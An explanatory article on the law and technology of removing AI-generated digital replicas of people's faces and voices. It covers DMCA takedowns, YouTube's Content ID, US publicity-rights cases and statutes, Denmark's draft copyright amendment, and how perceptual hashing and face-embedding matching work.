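# Can copyright-style matching and takedown protect people from AI replicas?

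## How copyright notices and automated matching work

Digital replicas are realistic computer-generated voices or images of identifiable people that show them doing something they did not do or materially change what they did. Examples include a new song in a cloned singer's voice, a fake video of a politician, and a nude image made from a classmate's school photograph. Some replicas are made with the person's consent, and the problems come from those that are not. Online platforms already remove unlawful copies of songs and films through a complaint procedure that the United States wrote into copyright law in 1998 and through software that compares uploads with the originals. Platforms and lawmakers are now extending both methods to people's faces, voices and bodies.

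"Heart on My Sleeve", a new song with simulated vocals by Drake and the Weeknd, was an early test in April 2023. Its maker, a TikTok user called Ghostwriter977, released it on Spotify, YouTube and other services on 4 April, and a one-minute snippet posted on TikTok eleven days later drew over 15 million views, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Nice for What?* (2023). Ghostwriter reported using AI to replace their own voice on the track. The YouTube page that hosted the song also held other AI "covers", including Kanye West singing a Drake song, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023).

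The song disappeared from the main services within days, and the reasons seem to differ by platform. Spotify and Apple Music control their own catalogues and can drop a track for any reason. The Verge's *AI Drake just set an impossible legal trap for Google* (2023) cites a single unnamed source who said that Universal Music Group, the label behind both artists, sent the streaming services no takedown notices. The copyright claim is on record only for YouTube, where a message attributed the removal to "a copyright claim by Universal Music Group", as quoted in the law review article *Fake Drake* (2025). YouTube's spokesman, Jack Malon, told The Verge that the company had received a valid notification "for a sample included in the video", and that the use of AI made no difference to its legal responsibility.

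It is less certain which sample led to the removal. Unnamed sources said it was the tag of the producer Metro Boomin, a two-second audio signature at the start of the track. Nobody established whether the tag was a real recording or was itself AI-made. Louis Tompros, who teaches law at Harvard, found the story plausible because a tag would be a direct copy of somebody's audio. But he warned in Harvard Law Today's *AI created a song mimicking the work of Drake and The Weeknd* that such notices are not public, so outsiders cannot check the grounds for them. It is fair to say that YouTube removed the song over a sample, probably the tag, and did not cite the imitation of two famous voices.

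As copies appeared, Universal sent YouTube a separate notice for each web address, based on the tag. It could not use Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system, because it did not own the song and so had nothing to register. Without the tag, its case would have been much harder because, as Perkins Coie pointed out, copyright does not cover the sound of a voice. The right of publicity, a mostly state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, image or voice, may cover it, but has no comparable takedown procedure. Universal had another theory, that training AI on its artists' music infringed copyright. Google, YouTube's owner, could hardly accept that while defending its own AI training as fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

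YouTube has since begun to detect AI-simulated singing voices, as Diab (2026) announced on 4 December in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*. Somebody also has to hold a right, make a complaint, answer an objection and bear the consequences of mistakes. Copyright has settled ways of doing all of this, but can they protect a person when the imitation copies no recording?

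### Notice and takedown under section 512

The procedure is in section 512 of *Title 17* of the U.S. Code, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A platform that stores users' uploads risks having to pay damages when some of them infringe. Section 512(c) offers a safe harbour, which protects the platform from liability if it meets certain conditions. If it learns that material infringes, or learns of facts that make this apparent, it must act quickly to remove the material. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. It must name an agent to receive complaints, and it must remove material "expeditiously" after a proper complaint. Under section 512(m), general monitoring for infringement is not a condition of the safe harbour.

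A proper complaint, or notice, is a written communication with substantially these contents:

- the signature of someone authorised to act for the copyright owner;
- the work that the upload allegedly infringes, or a representative list if there are many on one site;
- the material to remove, with enough information for the platform to find it;
- contact details for the sender;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner, its agent nor the law authorises the use;
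- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the owner.

The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to represent the owner, so someone who represents the owner but is wrong about infringement has not committed perjury. A notice that lacks these elements does not count as giving the platform knowledge of infringement, but if it identifies the work, the material and the sender, the platform must try to obtain the rest.

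A platform that receives a complete notice can leave the material up, but it then loses the safe harbour for that item. Removing the material is safer. Section 512(g) also protects the platform from liability to the uploader for a good-faith removal, even if the material later proves lawful. For hosted material, this protection applies only if the platform promptly tells the uploader about the removal and honours any counter-notice, the uploader's formal objection.

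A counter-notice has stricter requirements than a notice. The uploader must state under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification, so the perjury penalty also applies to the merits of the dispute. They must also give their name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agree to accept legal papers from the complainant, who receives a copy of the counter-notice. Uploaders worried about exposing personal details can have a lawyer file for them, according to YouTube's *Submit a copyright counter notification*, but not every uploader has a lawyer.

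The platform then restores the material 10 to 14 business days after it receives the counter-notice, unless the complainant first reports having filed a lawsuit to restrain the uploader. The complainant must therefore sue to keep the material down. Even an uploader who is in the right can lose two weeks, which may be the whole period in which a news clip or campaign video matters.

Section 512 also has provisions on repeat infringers and false claims. To qualify for the safe harbour, a platform must adopt, announce and reasonably implement a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts "in appropriate circumstances", a phrase the section does not define. On YouTube, a valid removal request brings a copyright strike, and an account with three strikes is subject to termination and the removal of all its videos, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. A strike expires after 90 days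 if the uploader has completed a short course called Copyright School. Under section 512(f), anyone who knowingly and materially misrepresents that material infringes, or that it was removed by mistake, owes damages and legal fees to those injured by the platform's reliance on the misrepresentation. The provision does not cover honest errors, however much they harm the uploader.

Neither copyright owners nor platforms have treated this system as perfect. The US Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study* concluded in 2020 that the safe-harbour system was "unbalanced", though it recommended adjustments rather than wholesale change. The problems it listed included repeat-infringer policies, the standards for a platform's knowledge of infringement, and how specific a notice has to be.

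The incentive to follow this procedure has also weakened. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court held that contributory infringement, a form of liability for other people's copying, requires intent. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a claimant can show intent only if the provider induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox supplies internet connections rather than hosting videos, but the reasoning bears on any service that knows some of its users infringe. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers* still expects most providers to follow the DMCA for the extra protection. That seems right, at least for large platforms whose businesses depend on licences from the same copyright owners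 who send the notices.

### Content ID, from reference file to lawsuit

Section 512 works one complaint at a time, whereas YouTube's Content ID checks every upload. YouTube runs Content ID under agreements with rights owners, and section 512 does not require it. Content ID partners made more than 800 million claims in the second half of 2022, over 99% of all copyright actions on the site, according to YouTube's *Copyright Transparency Report*. A claim is an assertion of rights over an upload, made by software or by a person, and is separate from a notice under section 512.

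YouTube limits Content ID to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of original material that users frequently upload, according to its page *How Content ID works*. At the end of 2022, a little over 9,000 partners had access, including film studios, record labels and collecting societies. Smaller creators can use a service provider that manages rights for them or a public web form. An intermediate system, the Copyright Match Tool, finds likely copies and lets the creator decide what to do about them. YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, compared with a handful for a bad notice.

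The partner supplies copies of the recordings or films it owns, called reference files, along with titles and details of who holds which rights. YouTube's *Best practices for references* recommends full-length files and tells owners to exclude segments that belong to somebody else. YouTube turns each file into a fingerprint, a compact code used to find copies of it, and scans uploads for matches.

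A match triggers the policy the owner has chosen. The owner can block the video, leave it up and track its audience, or monetise it by running advertisements, sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader. Policies can vary by country, so a video may earn money for a label in one place and be unavailable in another. Owners can send doubtful matches to manual review, and some can manually claim copies that the software missed. A claim alone does not give the uploader a copyright strike. However, an active claim blocks any Short (YouTube's vertical format) that runs between one and three minutes, whatever the owner's policy, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

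An uploader who objects goes through a series of steps, which begin inside YouTube's own system and end under section 512.

| Step | Claimant's time to respond | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | 30 days | The claimant releases the claim, reinstates it, lets it expire or files a removal request |
| Appeal | 7 days | The claimant releases the claim, lets it expire or files a removal request |
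| Formal removal request | None | If the request is valid, YouTube removes the video and the channel gets a strike |
| Counter-notice | 10 business days | The claimant shows evidence of legal action, or YouTube restores the video |

Oddly, the claimant judges both the dispute and the appeal. YouTube's *Dispute a copyright claim* justifies this on the ground that the company does not know who has licensed what and cannot determine fair use. After a dispute, the claimant can simply reinstate the claim, but after an appeal it must either release the claim or make a formal legal request for removal. If the uploader then sends a counter-notice, the claimant must take legal action. The uploader also runs a risk, because the claimant can file a removal request at any stage, and a valid one turns a claim that carried no penalty into a strike.

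Delay matters most when the claim blocks the video. A claimant who uses every day allowed can keep a lawful video blocked for about seven weeks before having to go to court (30 days, then 7, then 10 business days), not counting the time the uploader takes to write each objection. According to YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, eligible uploaders of blocked videos have been able since September 2022 to skip the dispute and start with the appeal. This cuts the claimant's time to about three weeks, but a strike could also come sooner.

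### Four assumptions behind the machinery

Notices and Content ID depend on conditions that usually hold for songs and films. "Heart on My Sleeve" strained all of them.

1. A reference file exists. Content ID can search only for what an owner has handed over. Universal could register songs from its own catalogue, but it had no file of this one, because neither Drake nor The Weeknd had recorded it. A section 512 notice has a similar requirement, since the sender must identify a copyrighted work.

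2. Ownership is documented. Partners declare who owns a work and where, and a notice carries a signed statement of authority. The records can be wrong. A talk show's owner may register a whole episode that includes a film clip, and Content ID may then claim the filmmaker's own upload of the film. In November 2026 TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026) reported a case in which such a claim took down a musician's own performance of a Bulgarian folk song. Still, there is usually a contract or a release history to consult. A person's face has neither, and permission to imitate it may rest on a private agreement that no platform has seen.

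3. A copy resembles the original file. People who evade Content ID mirror the picture, shift the pitch or add a frame, and YouTube keeps adapting its matching to see through such changes. It also has to stop at a certain point: in the words of YouTube, the system must not "inaccurately sweep in similar works". For copyright this is the right limit, since anyone may write a song in Drake's style. A digital replica falls on the far side of it, because it can share a voice with the singer's recordings and nothing else. A system built to catch replicas has to look for just the kind of similarity that a good copyright matcher ignores.

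4. Money can settle most conflicts. In the second half of 2022 rights owners chose to monetise over 90% of Content ID claims, which kept the videos online and gave both sides less to fight about. Revenue can keep accruing during a dispute, and YouTube pays it to the appropriate party afterwards. Some singers might accept that arrangement for an imitation of their voice. A woman who finds her face in a sexual video will want it gone, and a share of the advertising would be an insult. YouTube's own likeness claims leave payment out: they now share a menu with Content ID claims, but they block the video and offer no revenue share, as Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reported in August.

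## Which right a likeness claim would rest on

If a replica contains no copied fragment like the tag in "Heart on My Sleeve", a complainant needs a right in the likeness itself. A platform can remove replicas under its own rules, as YouTube does, but it can also change those rules, and it risks little in court by ignoring a complaint not backed by an enforceable right. Several rights might apply, most of them decades older than generative AI. Each developed in response to a particular kind of wrong, and replicas cause several kinds.

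### Six harms

| Harm | Interest injured | Who can say whether it was authorised | Lawful uses | How fast the harm spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsement | Commercial value of the person's identity | The person or an agent, usually with a contract to check | Common, but nearly all licensed | Days or weeks, while the advertisement runs |
| Substitute performance | Livelihood, and control over one's own work | The performer, label or studio, who may disagree | Common: licensed clones, dubbing, parody | Days for a hit song, years for lost work |
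| Sexual depiction | Dignity and bodily privacy | Only the person depicted | Rare | Hours, and copies persist |
| Impersonation for fraud | The victim's money and the imitated person's good name | The imitated person, though the victim may notice first | Almost none, apart from news reports and warnings | Minutes to hours |
| Political or reputational falsehood | Reputation, and voters' ability to judge | The person can deny consent, but satire needs none | Very common: satire, criticism, campaign videos | Hours to days, worst just before a vote |
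| Replicas of the dead | Family feelings and the value of the estate | Heirs, or whoever bought the rights | Common: documentaries, biographical films | Usually weeks or longer |

The last two columns are rough judgements, but the differences between the rows are large enough to matter. For sexual images and fraud, the depicted person's denial of consent almost settles the question. It settles much less in politics, because politicians rarely agree to being mocked and the law does not require their consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that Karsten Hønge, a Danish politician, has appeared in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. If he complained about a deceptive post and an obvious joke, he could truthfully say of both that he had not consented.

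Political clips are also hard because they need quick decisions and the chance of error is high. A platform can reasonably remove a suspected fraud before reviewing it, but doing the same with campaign videos would remove a good deal of lawful speech when it matters.

### From privacy to publicity

In 1890, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* that the law should protect people from unwanted exposure in newspapers and photographs, even when nothing published was false. They based this protection on a person's "inviolate personality" rather than on property.

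Courts were slow to agree. In *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box* (1902), New York's highest court gave no remedy to Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had put on thousands of posters without her consent. The decision was unpopular, and in 1903 the legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. That ban is still in force as sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which now also cover voices.

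By 1960 the case law had grown enough for William Prosser, the leading American scholar of torts (civil wrongs), to sort it into four kinds of privacy claim:

- intrusion on a person's seclusion;
- public disclosure of embarrassing private facts;
- publicity that places a person in a false light;
- appropriation of a person's name or likeness for one's own advantage.

Some replicas fit this scheme better than others. A fake nude discloses no private fact, because the body in it is invented, and making one from a public photograph may involve no intrusion. False light is a closer fit, but some states do not recognise it, and it requires a portrayal that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Appropriation fits false endorsements well.

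The right of publicity developed out of appropriation and got its name in *Haelan v. Topps* (1953), a dispute between two chewing-gum companies. Haelan held exclusive contracts with baseball players to print their photographs on its cards, and Topps persuaded some of the same players to sign with it. Topps argued that the players had only a personal right of privacy, so Haelan's contracts were just promises not to sue. Judge Jerome Frank held that a person also has a right in the publicity value of his photograph and can grant somebody else the exclusive use of it. A company could therefore enforce the right in another person's likeness from the beginning.

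*Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977) is the only right-of-publicity case that the US Supreme Court has decided. Hugo Zacchini performed as a human cannonball, and a television station broadcast his entire 15-second act on the news. The Court held, five to four, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech did not excuse the broadcast. The majority compared Zacchini's interest to the one behind patents and copyright, since people who can watch the whole act on television have less reason to pay for a ticket. The broadcast was a substitute for the live performance, but it showed Zacchini's real act, whereas a voice clone can perform songs the singer never sang.

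The closest precedent for voice cloning is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency had permission to use a song that Bette Midler had made famous, but she refused to sing it, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this could be a tort under California law. Its rule covers deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. An unknown voice actor would struggle to meet those conditions, and so would a famous singer whose imitator isn't selling anything.

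Four years later the same court went further in *White v. Samsung* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*, which Vanna White co-hosted. The judges agreed that the robot was not her "likeness" under California's statute, but they let her sue under the state's judge-made law because viewers would know whom the advertisement meant. In a well-known dissent, Judge Alex Kozinski objected that a right to stop people from evoking a celebrity takes too much away from everyone else. His objection also applies to matching systems, since no face or voice matcher would have found the robot, and one tuned to find it would also flag impressionists.

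### Why copyright protects the recording

In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken had to decide how these old rules apply to AI clones. Anonymous buyers on the freelance marketplace Fiverr paid two New York voice actors for recordings, giving Paul Lehrman $1,200 and Linnea Sage $400. One buyer promised to use the recordings only for internal academic research, and the other said they were test scripts for radio ads. According to the complaint, both buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company, which then sold clones of the two voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

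Oetken ruled in July 2025 on Lovo's request to dismiss the case, so he assumed that the actors' allegations were true. He separated their copyright claims by what Lovo had copied. The claim over Sage's real recording, part of which Lovo had played in a presentation to investors, survived. He dismissed the claim about AI training because the complaint never explained what training involves, but he let the actors try again. He rejected the claim about the clones' new speech outright.

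It failed because of section 114(b) of the Copyright Act. The owner of a sound recording can stop people from duplicating or altering the actual sounds in it, but not from independently recording other sounds, even if those "imitate or simulate" the original. Cover bands and impressionists have long relied on this rule. The clones copied pitch, timbre and cadence while speaking different words, which Oetken treated as mimicry. He left open the case of a clone that reproduces an existing recording exactly. A copyright notice therefore works against a replica only if the replica contains some real audio or footage.

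The actors did better under the 1903 New York statute. Lovo argued that because New York had passed a separate section on digital replicas of dead performers, the older sections must not cover replicas of the living. HHR Art Law (2025) had read the statute the same way six months earlier. Oetken rejected the argument. New York's highest court had already held, in a 2018 case that the actress Lindsay Lohan brought against a video-game maker, that a computer-generated image can count as a "portrait". He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly, since the statute exists to protect a person's identity. He also accepted that the one-year time limit might restart as a clone keeps producing new clips.

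This precedent is useful but narrow. It is one trial court's ruling on an early motion, and the New York sections cover only advertising and trade, so they usually wouldn't cover a fake nude posted out of spite or a false political speech.

### Replica laws in Tennessee, California and New York

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, has been in force since 1 July 2024. It gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. "Voice" includes a simulation if listeners can readily attribute it to a particular person. There are three main grounds for a lawsuit:

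- knowingly using someone's identity without consent in advertising, sales or fundraising;
- making a voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person did not authorise it;
- distributing a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's photograph, voice or likeness, again with knowledge that this was unauthorised.

The second ground does not require commercial use. Tennessee's earlier law covered only advertising, sales and fundraising, according to an analysis on JD Supra. Alston & Bird reports that violations are also a crime, punishable by up to eleven months and 29 days in jail.

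The Act has exceptions for news, comment, satire, parody, scholarship and fleeting uses, among others, but they apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. Taken literally, they add little to what the Constitution already protects. A moderator deciding whether a parody can stay up has to answer a constitutional question, whereas in copyright the moderator could at least consult fair-use cases.

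Two other terms show the influence of the music business. A record label with an exclusive contract can sue in its own name, which would have helped Universal in 2023. The exclusive right lasts for ten years after death, and then until the estate goes two years without using it. Keeping a recognisable recording on sale counts as use, so a singer's estate may never lose the right if the catalogue stays on streaming services.

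California has separate rules for the living and the dead. Its main statute for the living covers knowing use of a person's "name, voice, signature, photograph, or likeness" on products or in advertising, and that list does not mention AI. *A quick look at California's recent Right of Publicity amendment* (2025) argues that "likeness" was always meant as a catch-all and should already include replicas. Senate Bill 683, which Governor Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, speeds up removal. A person can now ask a court for a temporary order, which normally gives the other side two business days to take the material down. In *Request for veto*, LaRoe (2025) opposed the bill for the First Amendment Coalition, a press-freedom group, arguing that such orders would harm freedom of speech and of the press because a plaintiff could seek one on an allegation of improper commercial use. The state's existing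 exemption for news and political campaigns still applies, but a publisher may have to comply with an order before a judge has fully considered the exemption.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1836* (2024) requires consent for digital replicas of dead people in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings. Damages are at least $10,000, and protection lasts for 70 years after death. Exceptions cover news, satire, criticism and documentaries, as well as biographical works with some fictionalisation, unless they create the false impression of an authentic recording. The right covers only people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because they died, so most families have no claim. Heirs must also register with the state before they can recover damages. The public registry is the closest equivalent in any of these laws to copyright's ownership records, but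 it covers only dead people whose identity had commercial value.

California also regulates the contracts through which living people license replicas. Fenwick's *California's New AI Laws Limit Uses of Digital Likeness* describes the rules on specific consent and representation in a companion law, Assembly Bill 2602. A clause is unenforceable if it lets a replica do work that the person would otherwise have done, it does not describe the intended uses with reasonable precision, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiation. A similar New York rule took effect in January 2025.

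A separate section of New York law, in force since 2021, protects performers for 40 years after they die. The state tightened its consent requirement in December 2025. It now also requires advertisers to disclose their use of AI-generated people who don't depict anyone real, as CMS's *The War on Digital Replicas* (2026) explains. That duty gives no claim to someone whose likeness has been copied, because it covers only invented people.

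### Whether a platform has to listen

Section 230 of the Communications Act is an obstacle to claims under all these state laws, but not to copyright claims. It prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, with an exception for "any law pertaining to intellectual property". The exception plainly covers copyright, which is why platforms need the safe harbour in section 512. Federal courts disagree about whether it covers the right of publicity.

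In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), the publisher of an adult magazine sued a payment processor and a web host that served sites carrying its pictures. Many of its models had signed their publicity rights over to it, so it could bring those claims as well as copyright ones. The Ninth Circuit rejected the state publicity claims because it read "intellectual property" in section 230 to mean federal intellectual property. The court reasoned that state laws vary widely, and that exposing websites to all of them would defeat Congress's aim of protecting online services from having to follow many different rules.

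The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, took the opposite view in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021). A security camera in a shop had photographed Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia newsreader, and the picture later appeared in a dating advertisement on Facebook. The court held, by two votes to one, that nothing in the exception's text limits it to federal law, and that Pennsylvania's publicity statute counts as intellectual property law. The majority based its ruling narrowly on that statute, which protects people whose name or likeness has commercial value.

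*CCBill* matters more in practice because it governs federal courts in California, where Google and Meta are based. A performer there can sue the person who posted a replica, if that person can be identified, but a suit against the platform will probably fail. California's new two-day orders may also fail against platforms. In *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), a defamation case, the state's supreme court refused to let a removal order bind the review site Yelp, which relied on section 230.

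Whether a right counts as privacy or intellectual property can therefore decide the case. A federal trial judge in New York held in *Ratermann v. Pierre Fabre* (2023) that sections 50 and 51 protect privacy and are not intellectual property law, so a model could not use them against online retailers that had displayed her picture. The statute that worked against Lovo, which made the clones itself, may therefore not work against a site that only hosts them. A federal intellectual property right would avoid the problem in both circuits. The pending NO FAKES Act would create a federal property right in voice and likeness that people can license, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026).

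### Denmark's amendment and Britain's review

Denmark proposes to add protection against replicas to its Copyright Act. The government and most opposition parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, and Denmark promoted it that autumn while chairing the Council of the EU, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The Danish right is not in force. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) gave 31 March 2026 as the expected start date, and the draft Denmark sent to the European Commission gave 1 July. The Commission issued comments in February, and the text was still a draft on 1 June, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill in parliament only on 8 October. She told B.T. she hoped it would take effect at the new year, so even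 on her timetable nobody can use the right before 2027.

The notified *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* contains two main protections against replicas. Section 73a requires a person's consent before anyone makes available to the public a realistic digitally generated imitation of their physical characteristics, such as face or voice. It protects everyone, including foreigners, whether or not they are famous or the use is commercial. Section 65a gives performers and artists a similar right over imitations of their performances. Both protections last until 50 years after the year of death.

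An imitation that is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or social criticism is exempt from section 73a, unless it is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. According to the accompanying notes, these include life, health, private life, reputation and property. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) describes the same exemption and limit in the October bill. Exceptions taken from copyright also cover reporting current events.

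Stampe's experience shows how hard this will be to apply. Somebody turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She acknowledged that such a clip might carry a satire label or sit on a satire page, but she still found it a violation. She said courts would decide what is satire and what merely uses satire as an excuse. Platforms will usually decide first, because the draft's main purpose is to give people a clear legal basis for notices under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires hosting services to deal with reports of illegal content.

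Danish criminal law already punishes some deepfakes. Since 2022 it has been an offence to share material that uses a person's name or image to manipulate their appearance improperly, but "improperly" requires a judgement in each case. Section 73a starts from whether the person consented, which is easier for a moderator to apply. Its remedies are modest for most people, because the draft lets courts order removal but includes only the performers' right in its section on compensation.

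Britain is at a much earlier stage. CMS describes the current law as a patchwork with no general right in one's image or personality. Performers' rights cover recorded performances but may not cover a wholly new one in a cloned voice. Passing off, a claim against traders who exploit someone else's reputation, rarely helps people who aren't famous. The government asked about digital replicas in a consultation on copyright and AI that closed in February 2025. Its March 2026 report proposed exploring options, including a new replica or personality right, but ministers had not published a draft of such a right when CMS wrote in June 2026.

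### Property or dignity

The case for treating likeness as property is largely practical. Melville Nimmer, a lawyer at Paramount Pictures who later became a leading copyright scholar, made it in 1954. He argued that privacy law did not suit celebrities, who want publicity but object to other people profiting from it. They needed a right they could sell, because a company that pays for an exclusive endorsement wants to be able to stop its rivals from using the same celebrity's likeness. With a property right, a court can also base damages on a licence fee, and heirs can inherit the right. A busy singer can leave enforcement to a label that has its own lawyers and monitoring staff.

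Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disputes both the history and the conclusion in *The Right of Publicity: Privacy Reimagined for a Public World* (2018). In her account, the older privacy law already allowed people, including famous ones, to recover for commercial use of their identity. After *Haelan*, she argues, the right could be separated from the person, so someone else could own it and decide what the person's face appears to endorse. She has also warned that creditors might seize it. In 2006, Ron Goldman's father asked a California court to transfer O. J. Simpson's publicity rights to him to help pay a wrongful-death judgment, but the court refused.

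Lehrman's dealings with Lovo show how easily a performer can give such rights away. Fiverr's standard terms allowed buyers of voice-overs to use them for almost any purpose except commercials. Lehrman had a stronger objection to the clone because he had asked in the chat for a guarantee that the buyer would not use his recordings for anything else. Many freelancers would not have thought to ask. If the right is freely transferable, a performer at the start of a career may well sign it over to whoever drafts their first contract.

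European critics make a related argument about Denmark's amendment. The Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz thinks it is the right idea in the wrong legal framework. A Danish parliamentary question recorded by Folketinget (2025) drew on his criticism and asked the minister to explain the apparent paradox of using copyright, which traditionally supports sharing through licences and payment, to stop sharing. Verfassungsblog warns that the new form makes voice and image potentially transferable. Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026), in *Copyright or personality rights?*, also question Denmark's choice. The draft requires the imitated person's own consent, which weakens the objection, but much would depend on whether a general clause in an employment or platform contract could supply that consent.

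A dignity right also has weaknesses. Damages for humiliation are hard to calculate, and if only victims can bring a claim, they have to find the replicas and complain themselves. In the United States, section 230 can also block such claims against platforms. But a right based on commercial value serves ordinary people badly. A teenager in a fake nude has not lost a licence fee, and a statute that requires commercial value, like Pennsylvania's, may give her no remedy.

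The law can provide several advantages of property without letting people sell their likeness rights outright. Legislatures can set minimum damages, as California has done, so that claimants need not prove a market price. An agent can send complaints without owning the right, as a copyright owner's agent does under section 512. In a 1999 case about Marlene Dietrich, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial side of the personality right passes to the heirs, though the right itself remains a personality right. Contract rules in California and New York allow licences for replicas but limit vague ones.

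It seems better for the right to stay with the person, who could grant specific licences and let others enforce it on their behalf. Companies would lose the certainty of outright ownership, and in the United States only Congress could settle how such a right relates to section 230. Platforms would also have to track who may complain for whom, since an agent's authority can end while a replica is still circulating or a licence to make one is still in force.

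## Detecting a face or voice compared with detecting a copied file

Someone has to find a replica before anyone can complain about it. A replica is usually a new file, so detection systems compare faces and voices instead of looking for copies. These systems make different kinds of mistakes from copyright matching and create a privacy problem that copyright matching mostly avoids.

### How file matching works

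The simplest way to detect a copied file is to compare cryptographic hashes, such as SHA-256, which are short codes computed from every bit of a file. Identical files always produce the same code and different files almost never do, so false matches are not a practical concern. But changing a single bit produces a completely different code, so someone can evade detection by saving a picture again at slightly lower quality.

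Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes because they describe roughly what an image looks like. Facebook published a widely used one, PDQ, in 2019. The documentation of an open-source version on pkg.go.dev gives the steps:

1. Shrink the image to at most 512 by 512 pixels and convert it to greyscale.
2. Smooth it and reduce it to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values.
3. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine. Keep a 16 by 16 block of the coarse ones, which gives 256 numbers.
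4. Find the median of those numbers. Write a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

The result is a 256-bit code. Software compares two images by counting the positions where their codes differ, called the Hamming distance. Unrelated images should differ in about 128 positions, since their bits agree half the time by chance. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of the algorithm, gives 30 or fewer as a good threshold for a confident match, while PDQ's own documentation sets the limit at 31. The two limits are normally equivalent, because half the bits in each code are normally ones, and two codes with equal numbers of ones can differ only in an even number of places.

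Suppose somebody downloads a photograph, compresses it and posts it again. Compression mainly discards fine detail, which PDQ ignores. The coarse values shift a little, so only those close to the median cross it and flip their bits. If 10 bits flip, the distance is 10 and the copy matches.

If somebody generates a new picture of the same person, on a beach instead of at a desk, the arrangement of light and dark across the frame will be new, so the distance will be somewhere near 128. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, the standard deviation would be 8, and a distance of 31 or less would occur about once in 10³⁷ comparisons. Accidental matches between real images are much more common than that because real images share some structure, such as a bright sky at the top. But showing the same person does little to make a match more likely, because PDQ encodes the whole frame and has no separate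 measure of a face. Two strangers photographed in the same passport booth could easily have closer codes than two holiday pictures of one of them.

Audio fingerprints have the same limitation. Avery Wang, a co-founder of the music-recognition service Shazam, described a well-known method in 2003. Software picks out the loudness peaks in a recording, each at a particular time and frequency, and turns pairs of neighbouring peaks into short codes based on their two frequencies and the time between them. Two recordings match if they share many codes with the same spacing. The loudest peaks usually survive noise and compression, but a new performance has different ones. Wang reported that the method could tell apart several performances of one song by the same artist, even when listeners could barely hear a difference. It will therefore not connect a singer with a clone of her voice singing something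 new.

File matching still helps in two situations. If somebody pastes a new face into a registered film, most of the frame stays the same and the film may match, but the claim belongs to the film's owner, not to the person whose face was added. Once somebody has found and reported a fake, platforms can use its hash to detect later copies. StopNCII, a service for people whose intimate images are being shared, depends on this, as do the fingerprint provisions of the pending NO FAKES Act.

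### How likeness matching works

Hypha's *Similarity at scale* places image-matching methods on a spectrum, from exact hashes through PDQ to machine learning, with computing costs rising along the way. Likeness matching is at the machine-learning end. Patrick Grother works on face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the main public evaluations. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, sets out a process that, applied to uploads, has five steps:

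1. Enrolment: a person supplies reference photographs or recordings.
2. Detection: software finds each face in an upload and aligns it. For audio, it has to separate the speakers.
3. Embedding: a neural network turns the face or voice into a list of numbers. Developers train it so that pictures of one person produce similar lists despite changes in pose or lighting, while pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The stored list for an enrolled person is their biometric template.
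4. Comparison: software calculates a similarity score between the new list and each template.
5. Decision: the system reports a match if the score reaches a threshold, which its operator chooses.

Real embeddings typically have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an enrolled singer's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and faces in two uploads produce (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). One common score multiplies the template and each face's list position by position and adds the results. The first face scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the second scores 0.36. With a threshold of 0.7, only the first is a match.

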